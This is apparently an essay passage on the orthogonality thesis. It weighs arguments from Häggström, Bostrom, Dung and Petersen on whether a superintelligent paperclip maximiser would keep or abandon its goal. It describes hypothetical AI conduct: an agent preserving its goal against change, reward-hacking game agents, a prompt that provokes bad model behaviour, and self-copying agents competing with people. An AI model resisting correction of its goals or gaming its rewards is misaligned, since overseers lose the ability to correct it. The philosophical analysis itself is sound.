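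An agent that counts all clips might consider counting only clips in use. If it keeps its goal, it will expand and make 10 million clips. If it changes, it will choose the modest plan and make 1 million. Changing would mean 9 million fewer clips, which is worse by its present goal, so it keeps that goal. An agent that counts only clips in use might consider the opposite change. If it keeps its goal, people will use 1 million clips. If it changes, it will expand, and the expected number in use will fall to half a million, so it also keeps its goal. Both agents can therefore reason perfectly and understand each other completely, yet still have different goals.

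Häggström allows for exceptions. In one, a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its program and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, and the two will preserve ecosystems elsewhere. The maximiser changes its goal because agreeing will result in far more paperclips than refusing, not because it has come to find them pointless.

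Even here, the machine might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a relative of the updateless theory that recommends paying Omega. Others have less reason to blackmail an agent that never gives in.

Another of the exceptions Bostrom lists is that storing a complicated goal takes memory, so an agent may delete a part it doesn't expect to need. A paperclip agent that was nearly certain that humans would survive might delete the part of its goal that covered a world without people. If everyone then died, it would have no view about the leftover clips.

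Häggström points out that calling a thought "accessible" to the Go player could mean either that the machine can consider it or that it can come to accept it. A superintelligence can consider any thought we can, but greater intelligence makes some thoughts, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, harder to accept because they are false. He applies this to two of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts, that killing all humans has negative utility and that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. If "utility" and "better" refer to games won, both thoughts are false, and the machine rejects them because it is intelligent.

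The same distinction helps with the rest of the list, which mixes facts about people with judgements about what to do:

| Thought | On the view that Müller and Cannon criticise | What a machine that only wants to win could make of it |
|---|---|---|
| I can't win if I am turned off | Accessible | True and useful |
| World domination may cause suffering and violate rights | Inaccessible | Largely a fact about people, which it could accept |
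| Stabbing the human hurts them, so I should avoid it | Inaccessible | It could accept that stabbing hurts, but not that this is a reason to avoid it |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | Inaccessible | It could agree if inconsistency would cost it games |
| Some things matter more than my winning at Go | Inaccessible | True of what matters to people, false of what matters to it |

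A paperclip maximiser could accept that nobody will ever use its clips and that people would have found them pointless. These claims are like the claim that stabbing hurts. The claim that it should therefore stop is of a different kind, and it is false by the maximiser's own standard.

### Could it be objectively true that the machine should stop?

So far, Häggström has taken "better" to mean better by the machine's own goal. Many people think that some things are better regardless of anyone's goals. He replies that we first have to say what "better" means, and that the machine may then agree about what is better and still carry on with its plan. If "better" means breaking fewer of the Ten Commandments, for example, the machine could accept that killing everyone would break more of them and still do it because it cares about Go.

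He thinks moral truth could stop the machine only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about it, but concedes that, if true, it would defeat most of his argument.

He also concedes some circularity in his reply to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why such a clever machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never really been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out. He therefore concludes only that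 some risk remains, since we can't be sure that the Tall Order holds.

The Tall Order might not save us either. If pleasure were objectively all that matters, the machine would give up paperclips, but it might then replace us with matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram.

Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that even a very strong link between moral judgement and motivation wouldn't protect us. Strong internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism, though realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists.

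A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists can accept that she could exist, but they say she only uses moral words and doesn't make genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a machine that announces "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. As Dung remarks, "This is not comforting." We could similarly insist that nobody really believes a thing is pointless while still wanting it for its own sake. The machine in the empty world would then lack that belief, but it would know just as much about people and paperclips as before and make just as many clips.

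Dung's argument shows that internalism alone doesn't make a machine safe. It doesn't quite refute the Tall Order, which also says that enough intelligence brings genuine moral knowledge. Dung answers that the professor lacks something other than intelligence. Someone who accepts the Tall Order would deny that this could be true of a superintelligence.

The philosopher Peter Railton offers a reason to side with the denial. He suggests, partly from evidence about psychopaths, that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other. Dung replies that an agent can be good at moral reasoning and have no wish to act on it. Dung also points to reinforcement learning, where researchers can train the same kind of system to maximise almost any reward, however silly. Some video game agents, for example, have learned to circle endlessly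 because doing so earned points. But Dung leaves open whether every reward could be used to train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards can produce such a system, then great ability would place some limits on goals.

### Learning what the goal is

Häggström says people try out one aim after another because they don't clearly know what they want, whereas the maximiser does. But a machine could also be unclear about what it wants, for example if its goal leaves open whether unused clips count. It couldn't settle this by asking which answer best serves its current goal because, as the two plans showed, each answer comes out best when the goal is read that way.

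Petersen argues that an agent has to fill in the details of a complex goal by making it fit with its other aims and beliefs, and that an agent that does this well would probably become ethical.

Petersen first has to show that an agent can learn a final goal. An agent that changes its final goal for no reason has learned nothing, but if it has a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. Petersen answers that coherence can guide the change without being a goal itself. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think he has improved. We could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, but "happiness" is too vague to have told him what to do. Petersen's answer seems right for people with vague aims, but it gives little reason to expect ethical goals, because a wicked goal can be coherent too. Petersen cites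 Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

Petersen therefore adds that a coherent agent's goals must be consistent over time. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, but says the man could still be excellent at planning and therefore highly intelligent.

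Petersen replies with a version by the philosopher Sharon Street. Her character, Hortense, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that Hortense plans badly even by Bostrom's standard, since Bostrom says agents have reason to keep their goals stable.

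Hortense's trouble, however, is that her goals change twice a week, whereas a paperclip maximiser wants the same thing every day. Street also described a creature that could be indifferent to future Tuesdays without conflict, because on Tuesdays it still feels pain but doesn't mind it. Street's examples seem to show that an agent's goals should be steady, not that they should be decent. An agent more like Hortense would want clips that people use, but know that it will want clips of any kind once people have gone, so it would have a reason to sabotage its own factory in advance.

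Petersen next argues that the boundaries between agents matter less for software. A program can copy or split itself, so there may be no fact about whether the robot that finishes a job is the one that planned it. The important connection between them is their shared goal. He extends this connection back to the machine's makers, who built it to serve their goals just as it builds successors to serve its own. He concludes that a coherent machine would take its makers' goals into account. It could work out why people wanted paperclips, and would aim to make useful ones.

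The argument looks weakest where it extends backwards from the machine's successors to its makers. A maximiser wants its successors to share its goal because they will then make more clips, but adopting its makers' reasons for wanting clips won't produce any more. While the machine is still unsure what its goal is, those reasons are good evidence of what its makers meant, but it has to follow that evidence only if it wants to do what they meant. Another machine might resolve its uncertainty by counting anything of the right shape as a paperclip, and its goals would be just as coherent.

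If the extension does work, it also works in an empty world, because the makers don't have to be alive. Petersen also considers a maker with terrible goals, a mad scientist who wants revenge on her old boss at an office supply store. Her goals grew out of other people's in turn, so he thinks the machine would have to reconcile everyone's goals, and that this amounts to ethical reasoning. But people's goals conflict, and a machine could reconcile them in many ways, including some that give most people very little weight.

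Petersen himself gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He finds each claim plausible but the combination much less so. (Six independent claims, each 82% likely, would all be true only about 30% of the time.) He also admits the argument doesn't apply to simple goals. If a programmer specified the alloy, shape and range of sizes precisely enough, the machine would have nothing left to learn about its goal, and we would be in serious trouble.

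### Many values instead of one goal

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) challenges the assumption that a highly intelligent agent could have one fixed goal. Animals evolved many separate tests of what is good or bad for them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. The paper calls these tests vicarious selectors because they stand in for natural selection, rejecting harmful actions before the animal dies from them. Hunger, fear and a sense of fairness work the same way. They often conflict, and nothing adds them up into a single score. The paper considers this an advantage, because one value can restrain another that leads to extremes.

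The paper then argues that a mind with a single overriding goal couldn't cope with the world. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites and nesting birds, and how its remedies for each might interact. It would need a sense of what is relevant, which the paper argues comes from having many values.

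The arithmetic shows that no agent can examine every possibility, but it doesn't follow that an agent needs more than one final goal. Chess programs have only the goal of winning, and they beat us without examining every game because they have ways of telling which positions look promising. A machine could likewise have thousands of rules of thumb about what deserves attention, all for the sake of making paperclips. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* answers that such shortcuts depend on a particular kind of problem and don't obviously carry over to others. That may be so, but a machine could be dangerous with any plan that worked, even if it wasn't the best possible one.

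The argument is stronger for language models, because they learn to continue text written by people and so pick up human values along with human knowledge. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* claims there is zero probability that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would suggest feeding people into the factory, because that is so far from anything people would consider a sensible answer. This seems too confident, since the science fiction benchmark showed that a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour can override much of what a model has learned.

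A language model would also be very good at predicting that people would call the leftover clips pointless, because it first learned to predict what people would write. If it chose its actions as it chose its words, by what people would find sensible, it might well switch the factory off. Its intelligence would help it recognise the situation, but it would stop because it had absorbed values that give unused clips no importance. Further training that rewarded it for making clips could weaken the influence of those values without making it worse at predicting what people would say.

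*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* ends by warning that if people let AI agents copy themselves with variations, selection would favour those that copied themselves most successfully, and they might come to compete with us for electricity. Such agents could have as many values as an animal does without valuing people.
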